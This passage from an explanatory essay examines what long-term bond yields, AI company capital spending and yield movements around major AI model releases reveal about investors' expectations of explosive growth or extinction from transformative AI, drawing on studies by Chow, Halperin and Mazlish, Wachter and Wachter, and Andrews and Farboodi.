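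Seamus Mac Gorain of JPMorgan Asset Management expected yields to stay high until AI companies borrowed less, which he thought would not happen until after 2027. He also said that the productivity gains had yet to reach most of the economy.

These claims all concern an investment boom or somewhat faster growth. None requires investors to expect 30% annual growth or extinction, so they are compatible with Halperin's view that markets don't expect transformative AI soon. In the same interview, he said that AI might well produce something like the late 1990s, with a large rise in growth but nothing close to 30%.

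Some market movements also contradict the idea that fear of AI raises yields. On 15 October 2026, the 10-year Treasury yield fell by nine basis points to 5.10% and the 30-year yield by ten to 5.43%, despite two reports of higher-than-expected inflation. Yardeni (2026), in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, attributed the fall to an AI scare that made investors more worried about growth.

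If AI investment had been holding yields up, doubts about it would lower them, so this episode is consistent with Yardeni Research's argument about the neutral rate. Investors may also have wanted safer assets. A single day isn't enough to distinguish these explanations, but a fear of extinction should have raised yields. *Rates investors unmoved by stories of AI bliss, or doom* also describes yields falling around AI model releases.

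### What company spending implies

Capital spending is also evidence of what companies expect, because those that invest in AI lose money if they are wrong. Wachter and Wachter estimate how much more productive AI would have to become to justify the five companies' spending. They assume that a company adds capital until the expected return on the last dollar just covers its costs. In their model, a company whose technology becomes twice as productive wants twice as much capital, so they can infer from the growth in desired capital how much managers think productivity has risen.

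They assume that AI capital loses a quarter of its value each year. The $155 billion spent in 2022 would then have been just enough to maintain a capital stock of $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027, they expect the companies to spend a total of $2,452 billion. If productivity rises by a factor of B, this has to cover one year's depreciation of the old stock, its expansion to B times its former size, and three years' depreciation of the larger stock:

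2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + B – 1 + 0.75 × B)

The solution is B ≈ 2.7. The total includes $1,090 billion for 2027, which is the paper's own estimate because no company has issued formal guidance for that year.

This increase applies only to the AI sector, which initially produces about 3% of the economy's output. On its own, it adds about five percentage points to GDP by 2030. The larger numbers in the paper depend on further booms. Wachter and Wachter assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030. There is a 25% chance that both occur, in which case the gain by 2030 is 58 points.

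Wachter and Wachter chose that 50% to represent the greatest possible uncertainty rather than deriving it from company spending. They support the choice by citing the wide disagreement among AI forecasters.

For the years after 2030, they infer the chance of a boom from share prices. The dividend yield of the S&P 500 was about 1% in May 2026. If investors require a real return of about 8%, including a 5% premium for the risk of holding shares, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. This implies a 4% chance of a boom each year. The result is sensitive to the assumed premium, because lowering the premium by one percentage point lowers the implied growth rate by the same amount.

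The most important result for bond markets is that the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point in Wachter and Wachter's model, even though expected long-term growth is about 7% a year. Under the Ramsey rule with γ = 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 7% would add five points. Wachter and Wachter attribute the difference to uncertainty. The high average depends on booms that may never come, and a safe bond is most valuable to investors in the futures without them. Shares, which do best in a boom, disappoint in those futures, so the extra return that investors require on shares rises by about three points.

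If this is right, the low rates of 2023 were weaker evidence against high growth expectations than Chow and colleagues thought. The prospect of booms could be adding half a percentage point to the 30-year TIPS yield without making the yield look unusual.

Company spending and bond yields could also differ because they reflect different people's beliefs over different time horizons. The managers of five companies can commit hundreds of billions of dollars, but bond yields depend on everyone with money to lend. Wachter and Wachter's depreciation rate corresponds to a four-year life for servers, so a company can justify buying them if it expects a few very profitable years. A 30-year yield depends on how much wealth people expect to have decades later.

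The companies may also be overinvesting. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom could be a bubble, like the one in the 1990s, when telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed. They also consider that each company may be investing in the hope of winning most of the market. According to Marcuard Family Office's *AI as a macro force*, the Bank for International Settlements has modelled such a contest and estimated that AI investment may be about 1.5 times the socially efficient level, or about three times if demand is less elastic.

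To allow for this, Wachter and Wachter repeat their calculation as if each company expected to be the only survivor. The implied increase in productivity still ranges from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. Each manager may therefore be very optimistic, but at most one can be right about being the only survivor.

### What the level can exclude

Long-term yields rule out a confident expectation of explosive growth. If everyone were sure growth would be 30% a year from 2036, the real interest rate for the following 20 years would be about 31%, as in Chow and colleagues' example. The 10-year and 30-year yields of 23 November imply a rate of about 3.4% for that period.

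Real rates are much less informative about probabilities well short of certainty, because we don't know what the yield would be without AI. The table shows what probability of extinction or extreme abundance within 30 years would explain the 30-year yield of 3.19%, for different assumptions about the yield without such beliefs. Each assumption is the average 30-year TIPS yield in a past month.

| Assumed 30-year real yield without these beliefs | Month with that average yield | Implied probability |
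|---|---|---|
| 2.73% | May 2026 | 13% |
| 2.02% | January 2024 | 29% |
| 1.42% | January 2023 | 40% |
| 0.87% | November 2017 | 49% |
| –0.44% | November 2021 | 66% |

The last row uses the lowest monthly average since the series began in 2010. A probability of 90% would require a yield of about –4.4% without AI, far below anything in the series, so we can be fairly confident that bond investors as a group don't consider extinction or extreme abundance nearly certain by the mid-2050s. But a probability of 10% or 20% would be hard to distinguish from zero.

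The yield curve gives a little more information about timing. If investors believed there was a 10% chance of extinction, all of it within the next ten years, this would raise the 10-year yield by 0.70 points more than the 30-year yield. On 23 November, the 30-year yield was 0.41 points higher than the 10-year, so if investors held this belief, the gap would have been about 1.1 points without it. A large term premium or heavy issuance of long-term debt could produce such a gap, so the curve makes the belief less likely but doesn't exclude it.

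Moderately faster growth is just as hard to detect. Halperin said that even 5% growth, which he considers astounding, would be hard to infer from interest rates. Based on the average response he and his co-authors estimated, a rise in expected growth from 2.5% to 5% would add about 1.3 percentage points to the 10-year real yield. Today's TIPS also provide no evidence of what investors expect after the mid-2050s, because none lasts longer than 30 years.

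## Would investors who expected catastrophe move prices?

Low real rates are evidence of low expectations of transformative AI only if people who expect it act on that belief in ways that change prices. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) assumes, as Chow, Halperin and Mazlish did, that they would. Its appendix argues that investors who expected such AI would drive up interest rates, bid up shares in companies that AI depends on and sell shares in companies that it could replace. If they expected a disaster, they would also rush to spend their savings, bidding up the price of enjoyable goods.

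In defence of market efficiency, Chow and colleagues mention two occasions when share prices reflected information that the public did not have. After the Challenger space shuttle exploded, investors seem to have identified the responsible company before investigators published definite findings. After the US announced its first hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose by 461%, from which the economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred that the bombs contained lithium.

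In both cases, a trader who worked out the answer could soon profit by buying or selling a few shares, but someone who correctly predicts human extinction can't collect anything.

### A bet that pays nobody

Suppose an asset will pay $100 on the day after transformative AI arrives. The money will be useless if the AI has killed everyone, and it will hardly matter if the AI has made everyone extremely rich. Investors who understand this would not buy the asset the day before it pays. At any earlier date, including today, they would buy it only in the hope of selling it to someone who had not thought this through.

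Well-informed investors normally correct a wrong price because they profit from doing so, but those who expect catastrophe have no such reward. One critic of the January 2023 post concludes that long-term real rates resemble an opinion poll of prosperous savers in the US and Europe and do not reveal what the best-informed traders believe about AI.

The argument assumes that money would lose its value in every future with transformative AI. Carl Shulman, a researcher who invests expecting such AI soon, rejects that assumption. He says many investors who share his expectation give weight to futures in which property rights survive, and invest accordingly.

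### Selling bonds before opinion changes

A trader can also profit before the AI arrives if other investors come to expect it. Chow and colleagues recommend selling long-term government bonds short, which means borrowing a bond and selling it, hoping to buy it back later at a lower price. If the 30-year real yield rises by two percentage points, a 30-year zero-coupon bond falls to e^(–0.02 × 30), or 55%, of its former price, and the short seller gains the other 45%.

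Their model assumes that transformative AI has a 15% chance of causing extinction and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year. If investors saw a 20% chance of such AI by 2043, the 30-year real rate would be 1.1 percentage points higher than if they saw none. At 45%, it would be about three points higher. A two-point rise would therefore require the average investor to put the chance somewhere between 20% and 45%.

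Chow and colleagues put the potential profit at $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone. Private investors held about $17 trillion of Treasuries, whose prices would fall by about 4% on average for each one-point rise in yields. A three-point rise would therefore cost those investors about $2 trillion. Bonds with over ten years to run account for slightly more than half of the market's sensitivity to interest rates.

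But the short seller has to pay for as long as she waits. She owes the bond's return to its lender, while the cash from the sale earns only a short-term rate. In mid-October 2026, the nominal 30-year Treasury yielded about 1.5 points more than the Federal Reserve's policy rate, and there may be a fee for borrowing the bond as well. Suppose the total cost is two points a year, and yields rise by two points after T years. Her profit on each $100 of bonds sold, discounted at the bond's original yield, is

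100 × (e^(–0.02T) – e^(–0.02(30 – T)))

The first term is the cash from the sale minus her costs. The second is the price of buying the bond back, which depends on how many years remain until it matures.

| Years until yields rise by two points | Fall in the bond's price | Profit per $100 sold short |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | $45 |
| 5 | 39% | $30 |
| 10 | 33% | $15 |
| 15 | 26% | $0 |
| 20 | 18% | –$15 |
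| Never | none | –$45 |

An investor who is right about AI still loses money if opinion takes 20 years to change. She could keep the potential gain at 45% by switching to a new 30-year bond every year, but she would still pay the costs. To break even on average, she would need the chance of a jump in yields to be more than 4% each year.

She also has to stay solvent. If yields first fell by one percentage point, the 30-year bond would rise by 35%, and her broker would demand cash to cover the loss. Chow and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They also accept that an AI might take over too suddenly for the market to react, though they think believing this requires assuming a very fast takeover and being considerably sceptical about markets.

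A more ordinary possibility is that the belief stops spreading. One reader of the post suggested that the investors most open to the idea might sell their bonds early, and then nobody else would be persuaded for years. Traders who expected this would not sell, and neither would anyone counting on those traders to push yields up.

Anyone who took the advice in January 2023 has probably done well, because the 30-year real yield has since risen by almost 1.8 percentage points. At the higher yield, a bond with 26 years left is worth over a third less than at the old one. But if the explanation Halperin gave the Mercatus Center for the rise is right, the trade paid off mainly for reasons unrelated to AI. A trader who sells bonds because of AI is exposed to everything else that moves interest rates, so the trade is a poor way to act on a belief about AI.

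### How much money do believers control?

Shulman's main objection is that investors who expect transformative AI soon are too few to set prices. He argued in 2023 that even with $1 trillion, they could buy only a small fraction of the semiconductor, cloud and AI industries, and that other investors would gladly sell to them at well above current prices. Financial analysts hardly discussed human-level AI at the time. By 2026 analysts often discussed AI's effect on yields, but mostly in terms of an investment boom or somewhat faster growth.

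We can estimate the effect on bonds using Chow and colleagues' approximation that asset prices reflect the wealth-weighted average of investors' beliefs. Suppose global wealth is $500 trillion, and the owners of $1 trillion believe there is a 50% chance of extinction within 30 years while everyone else ignores the possibility. The weighted average probability is then 0.1%, which adds about a third of a basis point to the 30-year yield. To add ten basis points, people with that belief would need to own about $30 trillion.

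Chow and colleagues reply that market efficiency doesn't depend on how many people hold a view. Those who know most have the greatest incentive to trade, and they can borrow to make larger bets. Prices can also change without much trading. If a central bank announces a surprise rate cut, bond prices jump at once because nobody will sell at the old price. Chow and colleagues add that if a price could stay wrong because the investors who were right had too little money, no informed minority could ever correct a price.

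This reply is convincing for information that other traders recognise as soon as they see it. But the case for transformative AI has been public for years, and most investors have not accepted it, so they will trade against anyone who acts on it. A minority can still win in the end, because correct bets make it richer and attract imitators, but this is slower when the bets take decades to pay off. Shulman gives the example of the 2020 US presidential election, when some traders made large profits by betting that Donald Trump would not overturn the result. The odds still stayed wrong for a while because his supporters kept betting on him.

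Investors who expect transformative AI also have better trades than betting against bonds. Shulman says the ones he knows buy AI shares, because the returns are higher, and some take out cheap 30-year mortgages. Chow and colleagues calculated that a triple-leveraged fund that bets against long-term Treasuries would return 162% if yields rose by three percentage points. A commenter pointed out that Nvidia's shares had gained about as much in less than a year.

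The investors with the strongest views on AI are buying shares such as Nvidia's. These purchases have little direct effect on the real interest rate, and share prices are a poor guide to beliefs about extinction. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish add in an appendix that even if AI goes well, a government might seize the profits, or the winning company might not be publicly listed.

Few bond traders probably have a view on the matter, either. One commenter on the original post expected that trading firms' internal messages would contain no estimates of when transformative AI will arrive. Another said that Jane Street, a trading firm where many employees follow these debates, does not make bets on interest rates that could take years to pay off. A reader of the version that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish posted on the forum LessWrong argued that clients pay fund managers to pick shares that go up, not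 to find out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10%, and that few managers would tell a client to withdraw her money and spend it.

Defenders of the post answered that if traders are ignoring an important probability, someone can get rich by estimating it. The start of the Covid-19 pandemic partly tests how quickly this happens with an unfamiliar danger. On 26 January 2020, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Chow and colleagues later published their argument, urged readers to worry about the virus. The US stock market began to crash on 20 February. Some people who shared that concern profited by buying options that paid out when shares fell. Others thought the market's timing was reasonable, because 21 February was the first day when at least three countries besides China each confirmed ten or more new cases.

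On either view, the market was at most a few weeks behind the people who raised the alarm early. But traders learn within months who was right about a pandemic, and those who bet correctly on this one survived to collect their profits.

### Spending more instead of betting

People who expect catastrophe can benefit from acting on that belief even if the market never agrees with them. They can save less, or borrow, and spend the money now. Chow and colleagues give an extreme example. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and you can borrow $10 at a real interest rate of zero. On average you will repay only $5, because you will repay nothing if humanity is extinct. Borrowing is attractive at any real rate below 100%. The same reasoning applies to donors, and Chow and colleagues encourage them to borrow to fund work on AI safety.

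One objection is that people sensibly plan for the futures in which they survive. If the world had a 50% chance of ending tomorrow, Bob might offer Alice $1 million today for her $1.5 million holiday home, which she would hand over the day after tomorrow. If she counts the $1 million as a certain gain and the home as a 50% chance of a loss, she gains $250,000 on average. But the money may do her no good if the world ends. If she counts only the future in which she survives, she has a 50% chance of losing $500,000, an average loss of $250,000.

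The two answers differ because the first assumes that Alice can get $1 million worth of enjoyment from the money in one evening. The Euler equation accounts for this by comparing the value of an extra dollar now with its value later. Rates can rise even if people consider the futures in which they survive, as long as they have something worthwhile to spend the money on before the catastrophe. That is easier over ten years than overnight.

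Over longer periods, each saver gains very little by adjusting their spending. Suppose Alice has $5 million to spend over 50 years, earns no interest and has a risk aversion of 1. If she is sure to survive, she spends $100,000 a year. Then she learns that there is a 50% chance of everyone dying in five years. Her best plan is now to spend $182,000 a year until then and, if she survives, $91,000 a year afterwards. Switching to this plan is worth as much to her as spending 3% more every year under the old one.

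If the chance of everyone dying is only 10%, she should spend $110,000 a year at first and $99,000 later. This change is worth only about 0.05% of her spending, roughly $50 a year, so she could reasonably decide not to bother. Yet if every saver took the same 10% risk into account, the 10-year yield would rise by about one percentage point. A risk can therefore matter a great deal for bond prices while giving each saver almost no reason to think about it.

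Even a billionaire who spent more could not move interest rates, because the extra spending would be negligible compared with global saving. The critic who compared interest rates to an opinion poll estimates that tens of millions of people would have to save less before rates moved noticeably.

Some people who expect transformative AI may want to save more. Households in Maresca's 2025 model do so because they are competing for wealth, but interest rates still rise. In his 2026 paper, which Marginal Revolution reported, the safe rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2% to 11%. So even if all savers responded rationally to AI, a low rate would not prove that they expected little from it.

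### Do frightened people save less?

The best evidence on shared danger comes from the Cold War, when fear of nuclear war was common. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) cites Gallup polls in which 52% of Americans at the end of 1983 put the chance of a world war within ten years at 50% or more. By 1989 the share had fallen to 29%.

Economist Joel Slemrod proposed that fear of nuclear war shortens people's horizons and makes them less willing to postpone consumption. In Slemrod (1986), *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, he tested this by adding measures of the perceived threat to a standard model of US saving since the Second World War. In Slemrod (1990), *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, he compared 19 rich countries over 1981–84. He estimated that, after allowing for other influences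 on saving, the net private saving rate was 4.1 percentage points lower where 10% more of the population thought a world war likely.

This estimate seems too large to be due to fear alone. If the 10% means ten percentage points, the fall in American fear between 1983 and 1989 should have raised the net private saving rate by more than nine points, an enormous change for a whole country. With only 19 countries, it is also hard to rule out that fearful countries saved less for some other reason, such as more generous pensions.

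Surveys of individuals avoid part of this problem. Russett and Slemrod used telephone surveys from April and October 1990, with a sample of 431 Americans according to Chow and colleagues. People who were more afraid of nuclear war were more likely to be running down their savings instead of adding to them, and they planned to save less. This held after controlling for many demographic, economic and psychological characteristics. *Did Americans' Expectations of Nuclear War Reduce Their Savings?* (Russett and colleagues, 1994) found that expectations of war significantly reduced US saving for much of the period from 1948 to 1993.

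These studies bear out Chow and colleagues' 2023 post rather than their later paper, which reversed the sign of the American results.

Research on individual life expectancy also suggests that people save and invest less when they expect shorter lives. Besides the studies from Malawi and of Huntington's disease, Chow and colleagues cite Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle, who found that Americans who were pessimistic about their own survival saved a smaller share of their income, even after controlling for attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and socioeconomic factors. In Sri Lanka, where deaths in childbirth fell suddenly between 1946 and 1953, Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney found that each additional year of life expectancy raised years of education by 3%.

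One critic thinks the education results are irrelevant to interest rates, because someone who gives up on a degree might save the money for her family instead of spending it. Studies that measure saving directly are more relevant, but most show only correlations, and gloomy people may differ from cheerful ones in ways that surveys don't measure. Chow and colleagues themselves say that the studies of nuclear fear have severe limitations for their purposes.

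Still, the evidence suggests that people don't plan only for the futures in which they survive. Fear seems to reduce saving when it is vivid and widespread, as fear of nuclear war was in 1983. We can't tell from these studies whether a 5% or 10% risk that most people rarely think about would have any effect.

Share prices during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 show what traders do when some of them can expect to survive. A study by Finer, which Chow and colleagues cite, used then-secret intelligence assessments to identify US companies whose headquarters were more exposed to the missiles in Cuba. These companies' shares fell more than those of less exposed companies. Burdekin and Siklos examined daily share prices in the US, Canada and Mexico and concluded that markets saw very little risk of the crisis leading to nuclear war.

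The second conclusion is open to the same objection as the inference from low interest rates. A trader who lived elsewhere could profit from correctly selling shares of a company in a threatened city, but a trader who expected all-out nuclear war had little to gain from selling anything. Calm markets in 1962 might therefore mean that investors thought all-out war unlikely, or that they saw no point in betting on it.

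### Which beliefs do markets have a reason to reflect?

Investors have the strongest incentive to trade on beliefs that will pay off soon, while they still want the money. These include forecasts of AI companies' profits, of how much those companies will borrow to build data centres and of how the central bank will respond. They also include predictions about what other investors will think over the next few years. Through these predictions, a belief in distant abundance or extinction could affect bond prices early. We should expect this effect to be weaker the longer opinion is likely to take to change.

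An economic upheaval that investors survive is much easier to price than extinction. Someone who fears that AI will take her job can protect herself by buying government bonds, but bonds can't protect anyone against extinction. Fear of disruption, which lowers yields, may therefore affect bond prices more readily than an equally strong fear of extinction, which should raise yields.

Investors have little reason to price a 10% chance of extinction differently from a 1% chance. Professional traders would earn nothing if extinction happened, and savers would gain almost nothing by preparing for it. The low rates of January 2023 are good evidence that most of the world's savers did not confidently expect transformative AI within a few decades, because if they had, they would have spent more and pushed rates up. The low rates are much weaker evidence that the best-informed investors had considered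 the possibility and rejected it.

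## What happens to bond yields when AI models are released?

If investors think that better AI will bring either explosive growth or extinction, long-term yields should rise when a new model turns out to be better than they expected. Andrews and Farboodi tested this with an event study and found that yields fell.

In July 2025, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reported that bond yields fell around major AI model releases. An early version of the study covered 15 releases from 2023 and 2024. Andrews told MIT Sloan that he had thought growth expectations might rise and found the decline "very, very surprising". By July 2026, he and Farboodi had doubled the number of releases and adopted new statistical methods.

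### Which releases, and why releases?

The 2026 version covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major update to its main series of models, from OpenAI's ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to its GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model both came out on 14 March 2023, which counts as one date. One date falls in 2022, six in 2023, seven in 2024 and sixteen in 2025.

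Andrews and Farboodi chose the four laboratories using Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by which of two answers people prefer. Each of the four had a model in the top five in at least 47% of the rankings in which it appeared between May 2023 and August 2025. No other organisation did so in more than 6%.

Investors can learn from a release what AI can do now and how quickly it is improving. The pace of improvement matters more for a bond that matures in 2050. An AI company's quarterly results also contain news about AI, but mixed with news about profits. Investors also learn about AI between releases, from research papers and minor updates. The comparison is still valid as long as some news arrives around the chosen dates, but it captures only part of what investors learned over the three years.

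Andrews and Farboodi measure yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release until 30 trading days after it, and repeat the analysis with 15 trading days on either side. Starting early allows for leaks. The US and British AI safety institutes, for example, tested OpenAI's o1 before the public could use it. Continuing for several weeks gives investors time to work out what a release means. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, gives the example of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. Nvidia's shares did not plunge until 27 January, in a sell-off that commentators attributed to R1.

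### Adding up daily changes

The 30 releases came within 38 months, so many of the windows overlap. For instance, six releases were within 30 trading days of 26 February 2025. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet two trading days earlier, and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 the next day. If we averaged the change in yields over every window, any movement on 26 February would count six times.

Andrews and Farboodi deal with this by using a regression, following Björkegren. They assume that a release has some effect α(j) on the yield on the day that is j trading days after it, with j negative for days before it. When several windows overlap, the effects add up. The change in the yield on 26 February 2025 is then

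change = α(2) + α(–1) + four similar terms for the other releases + unrelated news

The regression finds the values of α that best fit the daily changes over the whole period. The total change from the start of the window up to day l is the sum of the daily effects:

β(l) = α(–30) + α(–29) + … + α(l)

For the shorter window, the sum starts at α(–15).

This method is exact only if every release has the same effect on yields at the same distance in time from the release. If GPT-4 moved yields more than Grok 1.5 did, the estimates blend the two effects in a way that depends on which windows overlap. Andrews and Farboodi accept this limitation because ignoring the overlap would be worse.

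The regression is run on 12 series of zero-coupon yields, seven for nominal Treasuries (with maturities from one to 30 years) and five for TIPS (two to 20 years).

### Could chance produce the same result?

Some decline in yields around 30 dates could easily be a coincidence, so Andrews and Farboodi calculate p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the actual one if releases had no connection with yields. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and marginally significant if it is below 0.10.

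They get most of their p-values from a permutation test. They draw 30 random trading days, with as many in each calendar year as in the real list, and rerun the regression as if models had come out on those days. They repeat this 5,000 times and count how many draws produce a larger fall in yields than the real dates did. If 50 did, the p-value would be about 0.02, because they double the proportion to allow for an equally extreme rise. Yields also tended to drift over the period, so they compare the real estimate with the average estimate from the random dates, which includes that drift, instead of with zero.

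This test assumes that, within each year, models were equally likely to come out on any trading day. The dates show no strong weekly pattern, though only two of the 30 are Fridays. A bigger problem is that laboratories may respond to each other's releases. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro the day after xAI released Grok 4.1. Twelve of the 30 dates are within a week of another. Random draws don't reproduce this clustering, so the permutation test may overstate the number of independent events in the sample.

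A time-shift test avoids the problem by keeping the release dates fixed. Harris (2020, *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*) and Yuan and Shou (2024, *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*) devised the test independently, and Andrews and Farboodi know of no earlier use in economics or finance. Andrews and Farboodi shift the whole history of yields forwards or backwards against the release calendar, one trading day at a time, up to 199 days in each direction, and rerun the regression at each position. This gives 399 estimates, including the one for the true alignment.

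Suppose the true alignment gives the lowest of the 399 estimates. Harris proves that the probability of this happening by chance could be as high as 1 in 200, rather than 1 in 399, because neighbouring positions use nearly the same data and give nearly the same estimate. Among any 200 consecutive positions, any two are at most 199 days apart, so at most one can have a lower estimate than every other position within 199 days of it. If yields behave the same way throughout, each position is equally likely to be that one, so the chance that it is the true alignment is at most 1 in 200.

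Andrews and Farboodi therefore divide by 200 and double the result as before. The 20-year Treasury yield has a time-shift p-value of 0.03 in the short window, which means only two of the other 398 alignments produced a larger fall.

Two features of the test make a real effect harder to detect. First, it is conservative. In Harris's simulations of 1,000 pairs of unrelated series, a version of the test that should have produced at most 50 false positives produced ten. Second, it needs 199 trading days of data after the last release it includes, so Andrews and Farboodi have to leave out the eight releases after 7 July 2025.

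The main assumption is that daily changes in yields follow the same statistical pattern throughout, which is questionable. Some of the shifts pair the first releases with yields from 2022, when the 30-year TIPS yield rose 1.8 percentage points in seven months.

With 12 series, the chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05 by luck is much higher than 5%. It would be 46% if the series were independent, but is lower in practice because yields tend to move together. Andrews and Farboodi correct for this by comparing the largest fall among the 12 series with the largest fall among the same 12 series in each random draw or shift. This gives a single p-value for each test and window.

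### The average decline

In a simple average over the 30 dates, nominal Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after a release. The regression also shows a decline, particularly at longer maturities. Yields follow the placebo average until 10 to 15 trading days before a release and then drop below it.

In the short window, the permutation test gives p-values of 0.02 or less for every Treasury and TIPS maturity of five years or more. The 1-year Treasury yield does not change significantly. The table lists the p-values corrected for the number of series, for all releases together and for two groups of releases described in the next part.

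| Releases | Test | 15 days on either side | 30 days on either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Time-shift | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Faster-news | Permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Faster-news | Time-shift | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Slower-news | Permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Slower-news | Time-shift | 1.000 | 1.000 |

For all releases together, only the permutation test in the short window gives a p-value below 0.05. We should expect weaker results from the long window even if the effect is real, because it contains twice as many days of unrelated news. But testing two windows also gives two chances of getting a low p-value. Andrews and Farboodi say that readers who want one overall figure can double the smaller p-value from each test, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test.

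The early version of the paper already used a 15-day window, and half of the releases in the current sample were added later. This makes it less likely that the short window was chosen because it gave better results, although the paper notes that most of the decline falls within it.

Björkegren found a similar decline with his own regression. His sample runs to August 2025 and includes 24 releases of closed models, which users can't download. Fifteen trading days after these releases, the 30-year Treasury yield was 13 to 18 basis points below its trend, and the 30-year TIPS yield was 7 to 10 basis points below its trend. Most of his closed models are also in Andrews and Farboodi's list, so this is more a check on their calculations than new evidence.

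The decline starts 10 to 15 trading days, or two to three weeks, before a release, which is a little strange. The evaluator METR had GPT-4.5 for only seven days before its release, and gamblers on the prediction market Polymarket began to anticipate the week of GPT-5's release only four days ahead. Rumours may spread earlier. Björkegren says that information about how much better GPT-5 would be had been trickling out for months. But the early start could also mean that something other than the releases was moving yields.

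The declines are also large in total. Björkegren calculates that, on the early estimates, the releases of 2023 and 2024 left long-term Treasury yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been, which he calls a puzzle. If all 30 releases had permanently lowered yields by ten basis points each, the total would be three percentage points. In an efficient market, surprises should go in both directions and roughly cancel out over time, so it would be unusual, though possible, for investors to be surprised in the same direction repeatedly for three years.

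### Do the declines reflect only the odds of extinction?

Yields could fall because investors now think two outcomes are less likely: extinction, or an economy so rich that money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi test this explanation with the ratio of nominal Treasury prices to the prices of TIPS that mature on the same day. If it explained the whole fall in yields, that ratio would stay the same.

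The ratio did change around releases, with nominal Treasuries becoming more expensive relative to TIPS at long maturities. The change is marginally significant at maturities of nine years or more, and the evidence gets stronger with maturity. Andrews and Farboodi conclude that changes in the probability of extinction or unlimited abundance can't be the only cause of the declines. They add that investors may have lowered their forecasts of long-run inflation. Changes in how easily investors could sell TIPS might also affect the ratio, as they affect breakeven inflation.

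### Separating faster and slower news

Because good and bad surprises can cancel out in an average, Andrews and Farboodi also sort the releases using forecasts from Metaculus, a website where volunteers predict future events. They use the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), which had over 1,900 forecasters by June 2026. Forecasters predict when a single system will be able to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on a set of knowledge tests.

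A release counts as faster-news if the median forecast moved to an earlier date between 15 trading days before the release and 15 trading days after it, and as slower-news if the median moved to a later date. There are 17 faster-news releases and 13 slower-news ones. Andrews and Farboodi estimate separate effects for the two groups in a single regression.

As the table shows, the declines are significant only around faster-news releases, where they are also larger than the average for all releases. Doubling the smaller p-value to allow for the two windows gives 0.014 for the permutation test and 0.06 for the time-shift test, so the evidence is considerably stronger than for the full sample. Around slower-news releases, no maturity shows a significant change on either test.

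Yields on investment-grade corporate bonds followed the same pattern as Treasury yields, but the S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly stayed close to their placebo averages around both kinds of release. The volume of Treasuries traded did not change systematically either.

Farboodi told MIT Sloan that short-term yields had not moved much in the early results, which suggested to her that investors expected AI's effects to emerge in a few years. When the larger sample is split, nominal yields fall by similar amounts at most maturities around faster-news releases, and TIPS yields fall most at short maturities. This makes it harder to argue that investors revised only their beliefs about the distant future.

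The Metaculus median is a rough way to classify news. It was April 2030 in a copy of the question from early 2025 and July 2032 by that August, when the middle half of the forecast distribution ran from November 2027 to December 2041. Over the same months the number of forecasters grew from 1,499 to 1,741, so the median may have moved partly because new people joined. Forecasters may also react more slowly than traders, since they have no money at stake. However, Andrews and Farboodi get similar results when they sort the releases by the 25th or 75th percentile of the forecasts instead of the median.

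### Bigger revisions, bigger declines?

Sorting releases into two groups treats a forecast that moved by a week the same as one that moved by a year. Andrews and Farboodi therefore also rank the 30 releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. A positive correlation means that yields tended to fall more, or rise less, when the forecast date for general AI moved earlier.

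| Maturity | Treasuries, 15 days | TIPS, 15 days | Treasuries, 30 days | TIPS, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.20 | – | –0.08 | – |
| 2 years | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 10 years | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 15 years | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| 20 years | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 30 years | 0.43 | – | 0.18 | – |

In the short window, most correlations for maturities of ten years or more are between 0.5 and 0.6. Andrews and Farboodi shuffle the forecast revisions among the releases 5,000 times to find out how often chance would produce such correlations. The corrected p-value is 0.003 for the short window and 0.441 for the long window.

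The figure of 0.003 is probably too low. The shuffling test, unlike the regression, does not allow for overlap between releases. It treats the 30 releases as separate observations, but releases in the same week share nearly all of their window. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, for example, came out on 5 and 7 August 2025, so they must have almost the same change in yields and forecast revision. Counting such pairs twice makes the relationship look more certain than it is.

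Still, the rank correlation helps in judging whether the two groups differ. A significant decline in one group and an insignificant one in the other don't prove that they do, because the slower-news group is smaller and its estimates are uncertain.

Björkegren compared the groups directly and found no consistent difference. His sample was different because nearly half of its 47 models had open weights, meaning anyone could download them. Yields tended to rise around those releases. Among closed models, his estimates suggest that yields fell more when the forecast date moved earlier, as Andrews and Farboodi found, but he calls these estimates extremely imprecise.

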